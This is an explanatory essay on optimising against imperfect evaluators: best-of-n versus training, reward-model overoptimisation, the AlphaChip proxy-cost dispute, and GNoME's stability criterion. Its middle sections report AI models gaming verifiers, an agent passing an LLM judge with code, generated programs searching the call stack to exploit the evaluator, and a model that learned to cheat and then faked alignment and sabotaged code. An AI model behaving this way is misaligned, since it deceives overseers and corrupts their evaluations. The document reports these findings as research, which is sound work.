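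The limit is 3.6 nats for n = 100 and 8.2 nats for n = 10,000. Filtering therefore changes a distribution slowly, since taking a hundred times as many samples raises the limit by only 4.6 nats.

Training usually includes a penalty that keeps the generator close to its original behaviour. If r(x) is the reward for output x and b is the strength of the penalty, the training maximises

average reward − b × D(P ‖ P₀).

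The best possible distribution is

P*(x) = P₀(x) exp(r(x)/b) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. One can check this by rewriting the objective as b log Z − b × D(P ‖ P*). The first term doesn't depend on P, and the second is zero only when P equals P*. Real training only tends towards this distribution, but the formula shows the direction of the pressure.

Suppose that a generator produces an exploit once in 10,000 samples, and that the evaluator gives it 1 point more than any honest answer. The honest answers all score the same. Best-of-100 returns the exploit with probability 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 1%. Best-of-10,000 returns it about 63% of the time. Training with b = 0.1 multiplies the exploit's weight by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which raises its share of all samples to

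(22,026 × 0.0001) / (22,026 × 0.0001 + 0.9999) ≈ 69%.

The result is very sensitive to b:

| Penalty b | Exploit's weight multiplied by | Exploit's share of samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 148 | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 69% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 99.998% |

For a user who wants one answer, best-of-10,000 is nearly as risky as the generator trained with b = 0.1. But after filtering, the user can correct the evaluator, and the generator will still produce the exploit only once in 10,000 samples. The trained generator produces the exploit in most samples before any evaluator scores them, and its changed weights are then used on new tasks.

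Best-of-n sampling can make an output at most n times as likely, a hard limit that training lacks. An exploit with an original probability of one in a billion therefore stays below 1 in 100,000 under best-of-10,000, while the ideal trained distribution with b = 0.05 would produce it about a third of the time. In practice, training can reinforce only what the generator samples, and the generator would probably never sample such a rare exploit directly. Training might still reach it gradually if each step towards it raised the score a little.

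### Too much optimisation against a learned proxy

In Reddy M and Karmakar's small experiment, a proxy's score rose while the true score fell. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect with models from the GPT-3 family in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They used this model to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller proxy models to predict its preferences. They then optimised answers against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

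With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

- Best-of-n sampling: d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The number α describes how quickly the answers improve at first, and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce the gain. For best-of-n sampling, the gain peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at d = α/β, where the divergence is four times its value at the peak. If the best n were 100, for example, the gain would reach zero at about 5 million samples. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000.

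Filtering and reinforcement learning gave similar results at equal proxy scores, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score, so the experiment doesn't show that filtering is better than training. Reinforcement learning did use much more divergence to achieve the same improvement, but a given number of nats doesn't mean the same amount of over-optimisation in both methods. The KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their settings.

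Random errors alone need not make the answers worse. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. The part of a high proxy score that reflects real quality is then, on average,

variance of true score / (variance of true score + variance of noise).

If the two variances are equal, an answer that scores 4 points above average on the proxy is on average 2 points better. The improvement is smaller than the proxy score suggests, but answers with higher proxy scores are still better on average. The gold score fell, so either the noise did not follow this pattern or the proxies had other errors, such as ones that appear mainly in unusual answers.

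Later work found the problem in other methods too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found a similar rise and fall in methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* reports that search guided by a learned verifier beats repeated sampling when there are few samples, but eventually does worse because the verifier misranks candidates. Stroebl and colleagues had found only a ceiling on accuracy when they resampled short programs, because their tests accepted or rejected each program and did not steer the search.

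Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimisation a proxy can support. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with up to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. If M is the number of comparisons and K the divergence in nats, the gain in true quality grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K).

This leaves out a factor for how much of the data is relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes about log M, more optimisation doesn't help and may do harm. Best-of-n sampling uses about log n nats, so the largest useful n grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. But the benefit of more data is small, since increasing M from 3,000 to 300,000 raises √log M by only about 25%.

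### Training against a verifier with a gap

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) varied only the verifier to test whether training on verifier reward causes gaming. Each of their puzzles describes several trains, including their cars and whether they go east or west. The model has to find a general rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". A weak verifier checks only whether the rule gives the right direction for every train in the puzzle, so a model can pass by listing the names of the eastbound trains without finding a general rule.

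The strict verifier renames all the trains and cars before it tests the rule. A rule about red cars still works, but a list of names fails because those names no longer exist.

The researchers trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B, a small open model, for about 500 steps each, one with rewards from the weak verifier and the other with rewards from the strict one. For the copy trained on the weak verifier, the weak and strict scores rose together until about step 250. The weak score then kept rising while the strict score levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart, where the maximum reward was 10. For the copy trained on the strict verifier, the gap stayed close to zero. The experiment had one run per verifier and used one kind of puzzle, but the runs differed only in the reward, so the weak verifier very probably caused the gaming.

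Helff and colleagues also gave 1,000 puzzles to finished models and counted the answers that passed the weak verifier but failed the strict one.

| Model | Shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, low reasoning effort | 0 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | over 80 |
| GPT-5 nano | 368 |
| Olmo-3 32B | 0 |
| Olmo-3.1 32B | 13 |
| Eight models not trained on verifier reward | 0 |

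Helff and colleagues conclude that only models trained on verifier reward take shortcuts. The table is weaker evidence for this than the training experiment, because they had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and because Olmo-3 32B was trained on verifier reward but took no shortcuts. The Olmo models are more informative as a pair, because Olmo-3.1 had the same kind of training for longer and took some shortcuts.

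GPT-5 nano, one of the weakest models on the hardest puzzles, produced nearly three-quarters of all the shortcuts. With more reasoning effort, GPT-5 mini took more shortcuts but also found more real solutions. It found a proper rule for 44% of the hardest puzzles at high effort, compared with 8% at low effort.

GPT-5 wrote one of its lists in the form of a rule, using conditions that named particular cars. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may encourage models to conceal such shortcuts. But the puzzles require a rule as the answer, so the model may simply have put its list into the required form.

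A model could still pass the strict verifier by listing each eastbound train's complete combination of colours and loads, since the list would still work after any renaming. Limiting the length of the rule would make this harder. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) proposes that training should penalise bad methods as well as wrong answers. It conjectures that models take shortcuts on science questions because a reward for the final answer makes guessing better than giving up.

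### A judge that accepted code as an answer

Evaluators that include a language model give a generator more to exploit during training. In *Gaia2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) built a simulated smartphone on which AI agents carry out tasks for a user. Their verifier compares the agent's actions with a correct sequence. It requires an exact match on details such as which email the agent replied to, and uses a language model to judge the wording of messages.

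When Froger and colleagues trained an agent on this verifier's verdicts, the agent learned to fill its messages with increasingly complex code. In one case, it had to find the contact who shared the most calendar events with the user. It sent a long series of nested conditions that named nobody, and the judge accepted it. The exploit appeared in search tasks, where the verifier checks only the final message. They report that adding a general check on message style stopped the exploit.

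They also tested the verifier on 450 hand-labelled attempts. Of the attempts it accepted, 99% were correct, compared with 53% for a language model that judged everything by itself. This is a good benchmark result, but it is weak evidence of how accurate the verifier will be in training. The labelled attempts came from agents running on various models, while training searches for the unusual outputs that such a sample is likely to miss.

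Gaming also continues in ordinary searches. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) describes a cloud scheduling task in which Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote programs that looked for the evaluator's functions. The programs inspected the chain of functions that had called them, searched for names such as "eval" and "runner", and tried to use what they found to score several options and submit the best.

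Legitimate programs reached about 0.01, while those that exploited the evaluator typically scored above 0.015, so the researchers discarded everything above 0.015. Unlike the area limit for circles in a square, this cut-off has no mathematical basis. It would keep a program that scored 0.012 by exploiting the evaluator and reject a real breakthrough that scored 0.02. Running the programs where they cannot access the evaluator would be a better fix.

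### Gaming that spreads to other tasks

In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found that a habit of cheating on coding tests can spread beyond those tests. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, either in extra training documents or in its prompt, and trained it on coding tasks that Anthropic uses to train its models.

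The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share its developers' aims. As a programming agent, it tried to sabotage code, including the study's own code.

Safety training with ordinary chat prompts only partly fixed the misalignment. The model behaved well in chat-like tests but remained misaligned when it worked as an agent. A developer who tested it only in chats could have concluded that the problem was gone.

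Three mitigations worked. The first was to prevent the model from cheating, which requires a better evaluator or some way to detect the cheating. The second was to use more varied safety training. The third, which the researchers call inoculation prompting, was to tell the model in the training prompt that cheating is acceptable. The model still learns to cheat, but this no longer leads to sabotage and other misconduct. A plausible explanation is that a model that cheats with permission does not learn to associate success with breaking rules.

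Inoculation prompting protects other tasks but does not improve the generator's candidates, because the model still games the evaluator. The study shows that gaming can spread to other tasks, but not how often it does so in ordinary training, since the researchers supplied the information about cheating. An evaluator of candidate programs would be unlikely to detect this harm, because it does not check the generator's behavior on other tasks. Filtering avoids the problem because it does not change the weights.

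### What training adds

The main argument for training is that it can find better solutions than filtering. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja et al., 2026) introduced TTT-Discover, which trains a language model on one problem at a time. The experiments used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. In each of 50 steps, the model produced 512 candidates, an evaluator scored them, and the system adjusted a small set of added weights. A run produced 25,600 candidates and cost about $500.

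For comparison, the researchers drew 25,600 candidates from the unchanged model and kept the best. On some problems they also ran OpenEvolve with the same number of candidates.

| Problem | Best human result | Best of 25,600 | OpenEvolve | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound in the minimum overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380906 | 0.380965 | 0.380876 |
| Running time of a GPU kernel, in microseconds (lower is better) | 1,371 | 5,390 | Not reported | 1,161 |
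| Score in a programming contest about fishing nets (higher is better) | 566,997 | 554,171 | Not reported | 567,062 |
| Score for removing noise from blood-cell data (higher is better) | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

The comparison with OpenEvolve is not entirely fair, because OpenEvolve's long prompts often left the model too little space for a complete answer. TTT-Discover fell short of AlphaEvolve on one mathematical inequality and did not significantly improve on the best human kernel in another GPU contest. Surprisingly, filtering beat AlphaEvolve's 0.380924 on the minimum overlap problem.

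Yuksekgonul and colleagues then tested the method on the first kernel problem with parts removed, to see what each part contributed. "Reuse" means the model starts from promising earlier kernels instead of from nothing.

| Training | Reuse | Best running time, in microseconds |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 5,352 |
| Yes | No | 5,274 |
| No | Yes | 2,061 |
| Yes | Yes | 1,203 |

Training alone achieved almost nothing here. Reuse alone cut the time by more than half, and adding training cut the remaining time by 42%. Much of the improvement therefore required no change to the weights, but the model needed training to beat the best human kernel.

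TTT-Discover's training objective favours the highest-scoring candidates. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average reward, but discovery needs only one excellent solution, so the method weights each candidate in proportion to exp(βR), where R is its reward. With β = 5, for example, if one candidate scores one point higher than 63 others with equal scores, it gets 70% of the total weight. In practice, the system adjusts β to limit how much training changes the generator.

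This method works well for building on a rare success, but it would build on a rare exploit just as quickly. A run of 25,600 candidates has at least a 92% chance of including an exploit that the original model produces once in 10,000 samples. The researchers gave no reward to candidates that failed validity checks, and outside experts or contest organisers reviewed the main results.

Later systems train a model separate from the generator. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) trains only a small model that suggests changes of strategy to a much larger generator. *HarnessTTT* (2026) trains a model that proposes better tools and workflows for the search. These designs need less compute for training and leave less to discard afterwards. But the reward still depends on the evaluator, so the small model can learn to recommend an exploit.

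### When training is worth its cost

Training can also save money when people have many similar tasks. If 1 candidate in 1,000 is correct, filtering needs about 1,000 candidates for every solution. A training run with 25,600 candidates then costs less than filtering after about 26 tasks, provided that the trained generator almost always succeeds on its first attempt and the training updates cost little.

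For a single problem, evolutionary search may be enough. Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026), in *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, used OpenEvolve to look for tables of zeros and ones with as many ones as possible, but without ones at all nine crossings of any three rows and three columns. The search involved no training and cost less than $30 for each table size. It settled three open cases by finding tables that matched known upper limits. For instance, it showed that the largest number of ones in a table with 11 rows and 21 columns is 116.

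The check is exact and quick. An 11 by 21 table has 165 × 1,330 = 219,450 ways to choose three rows and three columns, and a computer can test them all. Each program in the search produced two tables. The first earned its full reward only if it broke no rules, while the second could earn partial credit for a near miss. The researchers tried seven cases where the maximum is known, and the search reached it in only four, so some of its other tables are probably not the best possible.

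With a sound verifier like this one, training is safer than the exploit example suggests, because the verifier accepts no wrong answers for training to reinforce. If the output with a probability of 1 in 10,000 is a correct answer instead of an exploit, the same arithmetic shows that the trained generator is right 69% of the time. Training also reduces the number of failed attempts, which matters when someone has to run every candidate program. As far as anyone knows, AlphaProof's training on Lean's verdicts was of this kind. However, soundness does not guarantee coverage or confinement.

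The other TTT-Discover results show that this assurance is weaker outside mathematics. An outside expert confirmed that the new bound in the minimum overlap problem is easy to verify. The organisers of the GPU contest approved the winning kernel but warned that it stores numbers in a low-precision format. The contest rules allow this, but it could cause numerical errors in a full application.

The blood-cell program is even further from a guarantee. It did well on two datasets not used in its training, so it had not just adapted to one set of cells. But the score on those datasets was only a proxy for biological accuracy, and the program's final steps directly optimise part of that score. Eric Sun of MIT, who reviewed the result, cautioned that a better score may not help biologists learn anything new. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also say that the benchmark does not guarantee biological validity.

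## AlphaChip: the dispute over proxy scores for chip layouts

Nobody can directly compute whether a program for blood-cell data has recovered the biological truth, but chip designers can compute how good a layout is. This takes hours or days, so a search that tries many thousands of layouts has to rely on a proxy score. Google published such a search in 2021 and later named it AlphaChip. Researchers still disagree about whether it beats older methods, though much of their disagreement is not about the proxy.

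### The placement task and its slow measurements

A chip consists of dozens of blocks, each with a netlist that lists its components and the connections between them. Most components are standard cells, which are single logic gates, and a block can contain millions of them. Macros, such as memories, are much larger, and most blocks have no more than a few hundred. AlphaChip places the macros on a grid one at a time, and a simpler method then spreads the standard cells around them.

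Engineers judge a finished layout by its power use, area and timing. Signals have to reach their destinations before the chip's clock ticks again, and a late signal can corrupt a result. Engineers therefore measure how far the slowest signal misses its deadline and the total lateness of all the late signals.

Nobody knows these figures until a commercial tool has placed every cell and routed the wires. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021), the *Nature* paper that started the dispute, says this takes up to 72 hours per layout. Slides by Groeneveld give 4 to 8 hours. *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of Google's work, explains that the method has to learn from hundreds of thousands of examples. One copy of the tool would need about 46 years to process 100,000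 layouts at four hours each. With the proxy, which Groeneveld estimates takes one second per round, the same number would take about 28 hours.

### How the proxy works

The proxy cost in the *Nature* paper is

wirelength + 0.01 × congestion + 0.01 × density,

and training rewards the model for making it small. Congestion estimates how much of the available wiring space the wires will need in the most crowded parts of the grid. Density measures how tightly the components are packed.

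The wirelength term estimates a wire's length as half the perimeter of the smallest box that contains all the pins the wire has to connect. Suppose the pins are at (0,0), (3,1) and (2,4). The box is 3 wide and 4 high, so the estimate is 3 + 4 = 7. (The 2020 version adds 1 in each direction, which gives 9, but it adds the same amount to every layout, so their order doesn't change.) A wire of length 7 can connect these pins if its branches meet at (2,1). If going around a macro adds 4 to the wire's length, the length is 11, but the estimate is still 7.

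For more than three pins, the estimate can be too low even if the wire takes no detour. Four pins at the corners of the same box also get an estimate of 7, although the shortest wire connecting them has length 10. Google's formula includes a correction factor that grows with the number of pins.

Total wire length is also a poor measure of timing. Three wires of length 4 have the same total as wires of length 1, 1 and 10, but if all three signals are needed at the same time, the second set is slower because the chip has to wait for the longest wire.

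Google's team simplified the calculation further, for example by grouping millions of cells into a few thousand clusters and measuring wires from the centre of each cluster. *Delving into Macro Placement with Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which Goldie and Mirhoseini co-wrote, reports that such shortcuts save a lot of time without significantly harming the feedback. But the finding is only about the shortcuts, and the proxy itself can still be a poor guide to the finished chip.

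### What Google claimed

Mirhoseini and colleagues wrote that in under six hours their method produced layouts that were "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". They compared it with human engineers and with RePlAce, a leading academic program, on five blocks of the TPU, Google's AI chip. The table gives wire length in metres and worst lateness in picoseconds (trillionths of a second). Lower is better for both.

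| Block | Wire, RePlAce | Wire, human | Wire, AlphaChip | Lateness, RePlAce | Lateness, human | Lateness, AlphaChip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.14 | 51.12 | 51.29 | 374 | 136 | 84 |
| 2 | 61.07 | 62.92 | 59.11 | 97 | 75 | 59 |
| 3 | 18.84 | 20.74 | 20.80 | 193 | 18 | 11 |
| 4 | 27.37 | 29.16 | 28.50 | 58 | 58 | 52 |
| 5 | 31.83 | 37.99 | 36.59 | 156 | 107 | 68 |

AlphaChip's layouts had the lowest maximum lateness on every block, although its reward did not include timing. Calling the results "comparable" is generous for total lateness, because the human layouts did better on three of the five blocks.

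The table also gives an early reason to doubt that wirelength predicts timing. RePlAce used the least wire on three blocks, but its signals were later than AlphaChip's on all five. On block 5, it used 13% less wire than AlphaChip but missed the timing deadline by more than twice as much.

### Replication, critique and reply

Google released code for the method in January 2022. By then another team at Google had written a study claiming that simulated annealing did better. This old method makes random changes to a layout and keeps those that improve it, along with some that make it worse, but fewer of these as the run goes on. A Google committee declined to publish the study because it judged that the experiments did not support the conclusions.

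In February 2023, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) at the University of California, San Diego, posted an independent test. They have since expanded it into *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*. They had to reverse-engineer two parts of Google's system, including the proxy cost, because Google had released them only as compiled programs. They concluded that annealing and human engineers did better than AlphaChip.

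In June 2023 the chip-design researcher Igor Markov combined both studies in a broader critique, *The False Dawn* (Markov, 2023). He argued that Google's method performed worse than human designers, simulated annealing and commercial software. He also alleged that the *Nature* paper had withheld important steps and most of the data needed to reproduce it. He repeated this allegation in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, which *Communications of the ACM* published in November 2024.

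*Nature* had meanwhile reviewed the paper again. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) reports that the journal added an editor's note in September 2023 to say it was investigating, then removed the note a year later and published an addendum. It quotes a *Nature* editor as writing that there was "little that actually needs correcting". This outcome counts in favour of the *Nature* paper, but a journal's review cannot replace a test on public designs.

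The reply by Goldie and colleagues makes three main complaints about the 2023 test:

- Pre-training: AlphaChip is supposed to practise on other blocks first, and Google used 20. Cheng and colleagues used none. On a public processor design called Ariane, an untrained model took 48 hours to approach what a pre-trained one could do in six.
- Compute: the test used 26 processes to collect experience, where Google had used 512, and half as many GPUs.
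- Convergence: on the four designs with complete training records, the researchers stopped training while the model was still improving or after it had become unstable.

Goldie and colleagues add that the test designs used 45- and 12-nanometre technology, while Google's chips use 7 nanometres or less. These are reasonable complaints about whether the critics tested the real AlphaChip, but they are irrelevant to whether the proxy score predicts a finished chip's quality.

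They also complain that Markov co-wrote one of the two studies he relied on without disclosing it, and that he worked for Synopsys, which licenses competing tools. Readers should know this if it is true, but it doesn't affect Cheng and colleagues' measurements.

Each side accuses the other of withholding data. Communications of the ACM reports that it asked Google and DeepMind for benchmarks of AlphaChip's performance and did not get them. Goldie and colleagues say they asked the San Diego group more than ten times for the netlists behind its results and did not get them either.

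### The tests of 2025

Cheng and colleagues answered the technical complaints in November 2025. They started from the pre-trained model Google released in August 2024, used 256 processes to collect experience, and trained for twice as long as recommended. They also added designs in 7-nanometre technology. On the one 7-nanometre design Google has made public, their AlphaChip runs reached a proxy cost of 0.761, better than the 0.787 they calculated from Google's published run. They were therefore probably running AlphaChip correctly.

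Cheng and colleagues compared AlphaChip with annealing on three processor designs in each of three technologies. Annealing had the lower proxy cost in six of the nine cases and the shorter wires in seven. AlphaChip had the smaller total lateness in more than half. Cheng and colleagues conclude that annealing remains superior, but they base this partly on the proxy, which they consider a poor guide. Their stronger evidence against AlphaChip is that human layouts were better in five of the six cases with larger designs, and a commercial tool had the shortest wires in eight of all nine cases.

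The three methods use very different amounts of computing time. For a processor called BlackParrot, AlphaChip used the equivalent of about 21,500 processor-hours, annealing used 896, and the commercial tool used fewer than three.

On the smaller designs, pre-training mattered less than Google's researchers had suggested, and a model trained from scratch reached a good layout about as quickly as a pre-trained one. On a design with 532 macros, the pre-trained model succeeded but training from scratch never converged. Annealing still found a layout with a better proxy score than the pre-trained model's.

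The critics also had to revise their own 2023 finding that AlphaChip did up to 10% better on wire length when it started with information from a commercial tool's layout. The advantage disappeared when they repeated the experiment on a 7-nanometre design. Goldie and colleagues had already reported no such advantage for a TPU block.

| Point in dispute | What it concerns | Position after the 2025 tests |
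|---|---|---|
| No pre-training, too little compute, short training | The critics' set-up | Largely corrected, with the same overall verdict |
| Old chip technology | Test data | The critics added 7-nanometre designs, but no recent TPU blocks |
| Weak version of annealing | Google's baseline | A stronger version usually beats AlphaChip on wire length |
| Secret blocks and missing code | Disclosure | Google's data and code are still not fully public |
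| Weak link to final quality | The proxy | Weak again on a 7-nanometre design |

The tests don't settle how AlphaChip performs inside Google. Cheng and colleagues left out the newer method that Google now recommends for placing standard cells, because they wanted to test the claims in *Nature*. They know of no successful reproduction by outsiders. Goldie and colleagues point to a reproduction by a separate team within Google, which outsiders cannot check.

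### How well the proxy predicts a finished layout

Cheng and colleagues tested the proxy by routing a set of AlphaChip layouts and comparing their ranking by proxy cost with their ranking by each final measure. They report Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If there are no ties, the rankings agree on a fraction (1 + τ)/2 of all pairs of layouts. This fraction is how often the layout with the lower proxy cost was also better on the final measure, and random guessing would give 50%.

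| Final measure | Ariane, 45 nm (2023) | Ariane, 7 nm (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Length of routed wire | 63% | 70% |
| Power | 52% | 66% |
| Area | 50% | 53% |
| Worst lateness | 60% | 53% |
| Total lateness | 52% | 55% |

The newer column is based on 30 layouts, so any figure below about 63% could easily be due to chance. On this evidence the proxy is a fair guide to wire length and power, but close to useless for timing.

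Goldie and colleagues object that the 2023 study covered only layouts with a proxy cost below 0.9, which left out most of its own results. A narrow range does weaken correlations, and the proxy may be much better at separating terrible layouts from decent ones than at ranking good ones. That would make it useful early in a search. But at the end, an engineer has to choose among good layouts, which are the ones the study covered.

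They also argue that machine learning often relies on weak proxies, citing language models, which learn by guessing the next word. The comparison doesn't help their case much, because developers judge a finished language model by what it can do and would not choose between two models only by how well they guess the next word.

Other figures from the San Diego group are more favourable to the proxy. To measure random variation, the group trained AlphaChip from scratch nine times on the 7-nanometre Ariane design. In 31 of the 36 possible pairs of layouts (86%), the layout with the lower proxy cost also had the smaller total lateness. Nine runs is a small sample, but the result is hard to reconcile with 55%, so the table may understate how well the proxy predicts timing in comparisons between complete runs.

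The proxy does much worse when it has to compare layouts from different sources. These are the results for BlackParrot in 45-nanometre technology, ordered by proxy cost:

| Method | Proxy cost | Routed wire (m) | Worst lateness (ps) | Total lateness (ns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 | 230 | 3,013 |
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.970 | 33.2 | 230 | 1,487 |
| Commercial tool | 1.024 | 23.1 | 144 | 356 |
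| AlphaChip from scratch | 1.057 | 47.8 | 205 | 1,203 |
| RePlAce | 1.151 | 26.9 | 191 | 868 |
| Human | 1.263 | 25.9 | 97 | 322 |

For BlackParrot in 45-nanometre technology, the human layout had the worst proxy cost and the best timing. Annealing had the best proxy cost and by far the largest total lateness. The human layout also had the worst proxy cost and the best timing for BlackParrot in 12-nanometre technology and Ariane in 7-nanometre technology, so the 45-nanometre result is not an isolated case.

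The parts of the score explain what went wrong. In these tests wirelength had a weight of 1, and congestion and density had weights of 0.5 each. But the three numbers have different scales. For the human layout of BlackParrot, the cost is

0.054 + 0.5 × 1.260 + 0.5 × 1.158 = 1.263,

so wirelength accounts for only about 4% of it. Annealing had the same wirelength score of 0.054, and its whole advantage came from lower congestion and density. Yet the human layout also routed without breaking any design rules. The proxy penalised it for crowding that caused no such trouble.

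Goldie and colleagues say the weights for congestion and density probably need adjusting for older technologies. They may well be right, and better weights might have ranked these layouts correctly. But someone has to choose the weights for each technology, and can check them only by measuring finished layouts.

Recent research tries to replace the proxy. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) notes that quality also depends on factors such as power delivery and electrical characteristics, and favours learning the reward from experts' layouts. The BlackParrot results suggest that these layouts are sensible to copy. However, a learned reward is still a proxy, and optimising too hard against it could go wrong as it does with language models. Judging by its full title, *PPAPlace* (2026) takes another approach, using objectives that span several stages of the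 design process.

### A weak proxy with a proper test at the end

A poor proxy can still lead to good chips if engineers measure the finished layouts before they choose one. Google's best evidence is a May 2020 comparison of AlphaChip with human experts and two commercial tools on 20 TPU blocks. The engineer responsible for each block ranked the layouts by their final measurements without knowing which method had produced them, and seven other experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one commercial tool by 13 blocks to 4, with three ties, and the other by 15 to 1, with four ties. It also came first more often than the human experts.

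No outsider can check this study, and Goldie and colleagues say the tools' licences forbid them to publish such comparisons. But Google has used AlphaChip's layouts in its products, with 10 in TPU v5e, 15 in v5p and 25 in Trillium, and it has little reason to put inferior layouts into chips its business depends on. Its engineers could reject any layout they disliked, so this use shows that AlphaChip sometimes produced the best available layout, but not that its proxy could identify that layout.

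### Exact checks on what a circuit computes

AlphaEvolve worked on a different part of chip design, where an exact check is possible. It proposed a change to a circuit for multiplying matrices in a Google TPU. According to Google DeepMind's announcement, the change removed unnecessary bits, and the new circuit had to pass checks that it still worked correctly.

Suppose a circuit adds two 4-bit numbers and stores the sum in six bits. The largest possible sum is 15 + 15 = 30, which fits in five bits, so the sixth is always 0 and a designer can remove it. A computer can confirm this by trying all 256 pairs of inputs. With two 32-bit inputs there are 2⁶⁴ pairs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years.

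Engineers use logic equivalence checking instead. They feed the same inputs into the old and new circuits and use a solver to check whether any input makes the outputs differ. If the solver proves that none exists, the circuits compute the same function, unless the solver has a defect.

This check uses the old circuit as the specification, so it can't catch mistakes in the old circuit, and the new one has to reproduce them to pass. Equivalence also doesn't show that the new circuit is faster or smaller, so engineers have to measure speed and size separately.

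### What sign-off can catch

AlphaChip outputs a list of positions for macros. It doesn't change which components are connected, so a bad layout alone doesn't make the chip compute something else. Later tools do alter the circuit, for instance by adding components that strengthen weak signals, and engineers can run an equivalence check on the result.

Before a design goes to the factory, it has to pass a final set of checks called sign-off. One check confirms that the drawn layout contains the connections in the netlist. Another applies the factory's design rules, such as minimum distances between wires. Timing analysis looks for signals that arrive too late or too early. None of these checks uses the proxy cost, so a layout can't pass them just by scoring well on it.

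A misleading proxy therefore usually leads to a worse chip or more work for the engineers. The target for BlackParrot in 45-nanometre technology was one clock tick every 1.3 nanoseconds, or 769 million ticks per second. The pre-trained AlphaChip layout missed this by 0.23 nanoseconds. If the designers slowed the clock to 1.53 nanoseconds, the chip would run at about 654 million ticks per second. The human layout would run at about 716 million, so choosing by proxy cost would make the processor roughly 9% slower. Designers who could not accept that would have to try another layout. A slower clock does not help signals that arrive too early, and engineers have to fix those before manufacture.

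Sign-off is less certain than an equivalence check because it depends on models of how transistors and wires behave, so engineers add safety margins. It also covers only the properties that somebody thought to include. A hostile generator might look for a layout that passes every check but reveals an encryption key through small changes in the chip's power use. Nobody in the dispute suggests that AlphaChip did this, and a program that controls only the positions of a few hundred macros has far less opportunity to do so than one that designs the circuit itself.

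## GNoME and the A-Lab: the dispute over predicted and synthesised materials

To check a predicted crystal, chemists have to make it and then work out what they have made, whereas engineers who distrust AlphaChip's proxy score can measure a finished layout within days. On 29 November 2023, *Nature* published papers on two systems meant to speed up the chemists' work. GNoME, from Google DeepMind, proposes crystals and evaluates them by their computed energy. The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Berkeley, tries to make predicted compounds and identifies its products from X-ray diffraction. Within five months, chemists had disputed the main claims of both papers.

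### How GNoME searches

Merchant and Cubuk (2023), in *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning*, announced 2.2 million new crystals, 380,000 of them stable. According to the GNoME team's own comparison, which Ready Tensor reproduces, other researchers raised the number of known stable crystals from 35,000 to only 48,000 between 2021 and 2023.

*Scaling Deep Learning for Materials Discovery* describes two ways GNoME generates candidates, one based on crystal structures and the other on chemical formulas alone. A neural network predicts each candidate's energy and selects promising ones for density functional theory (DFT), a slower calculation based on quantum mechanics. The DFT results then train the network for the next round. The network is therefore a proxy for DFT, which is itself a proxy for making the crystal.

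### The convex hull

GNoME counts a crystal as stable if its atoms could not reach a lower energy by rearranging into other compounds. Suppose that pure A and pure B have energy 0, and that the compound AB has an energy of −1.0 electronvolts (eV) per atom. A candidate A₃B has to compete with a mixture of AB and leftover A. Of its four atoms, two can form AB and two remain as pure A, so the mixture's energy is

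(2 × −1.0 + 2 × 0) / 4 = −0.5 eV per atom.

The lowest energies such mixtures can reach at each composition form a boundary called the convex hull. A candidate A₃B at −0.52 eV lies below the hull and counts as stable, while one at −0.48 eV does not. An error of 0.03 eV in the candidate's energy could reverse either classification.

Errors in the energies of the candidate's competitors matter too. If the true energy of AB is −1.1, the hull at A₃B drops to −0.55, and the candidate at −0.52 is unstable even though its own energy was right. A competitor that nobody has considered can have the same effect. For example, a compound A₂B at −0.75 would lower the hull at A₃B to about −0.56. This is why GNoME has two headline numbers. The 2.2 million crystals were stable relative to the compounds already in the Materials Project, a public database, but only about 380,000 remained stable once GNoME's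 crystals were also compared with each other.

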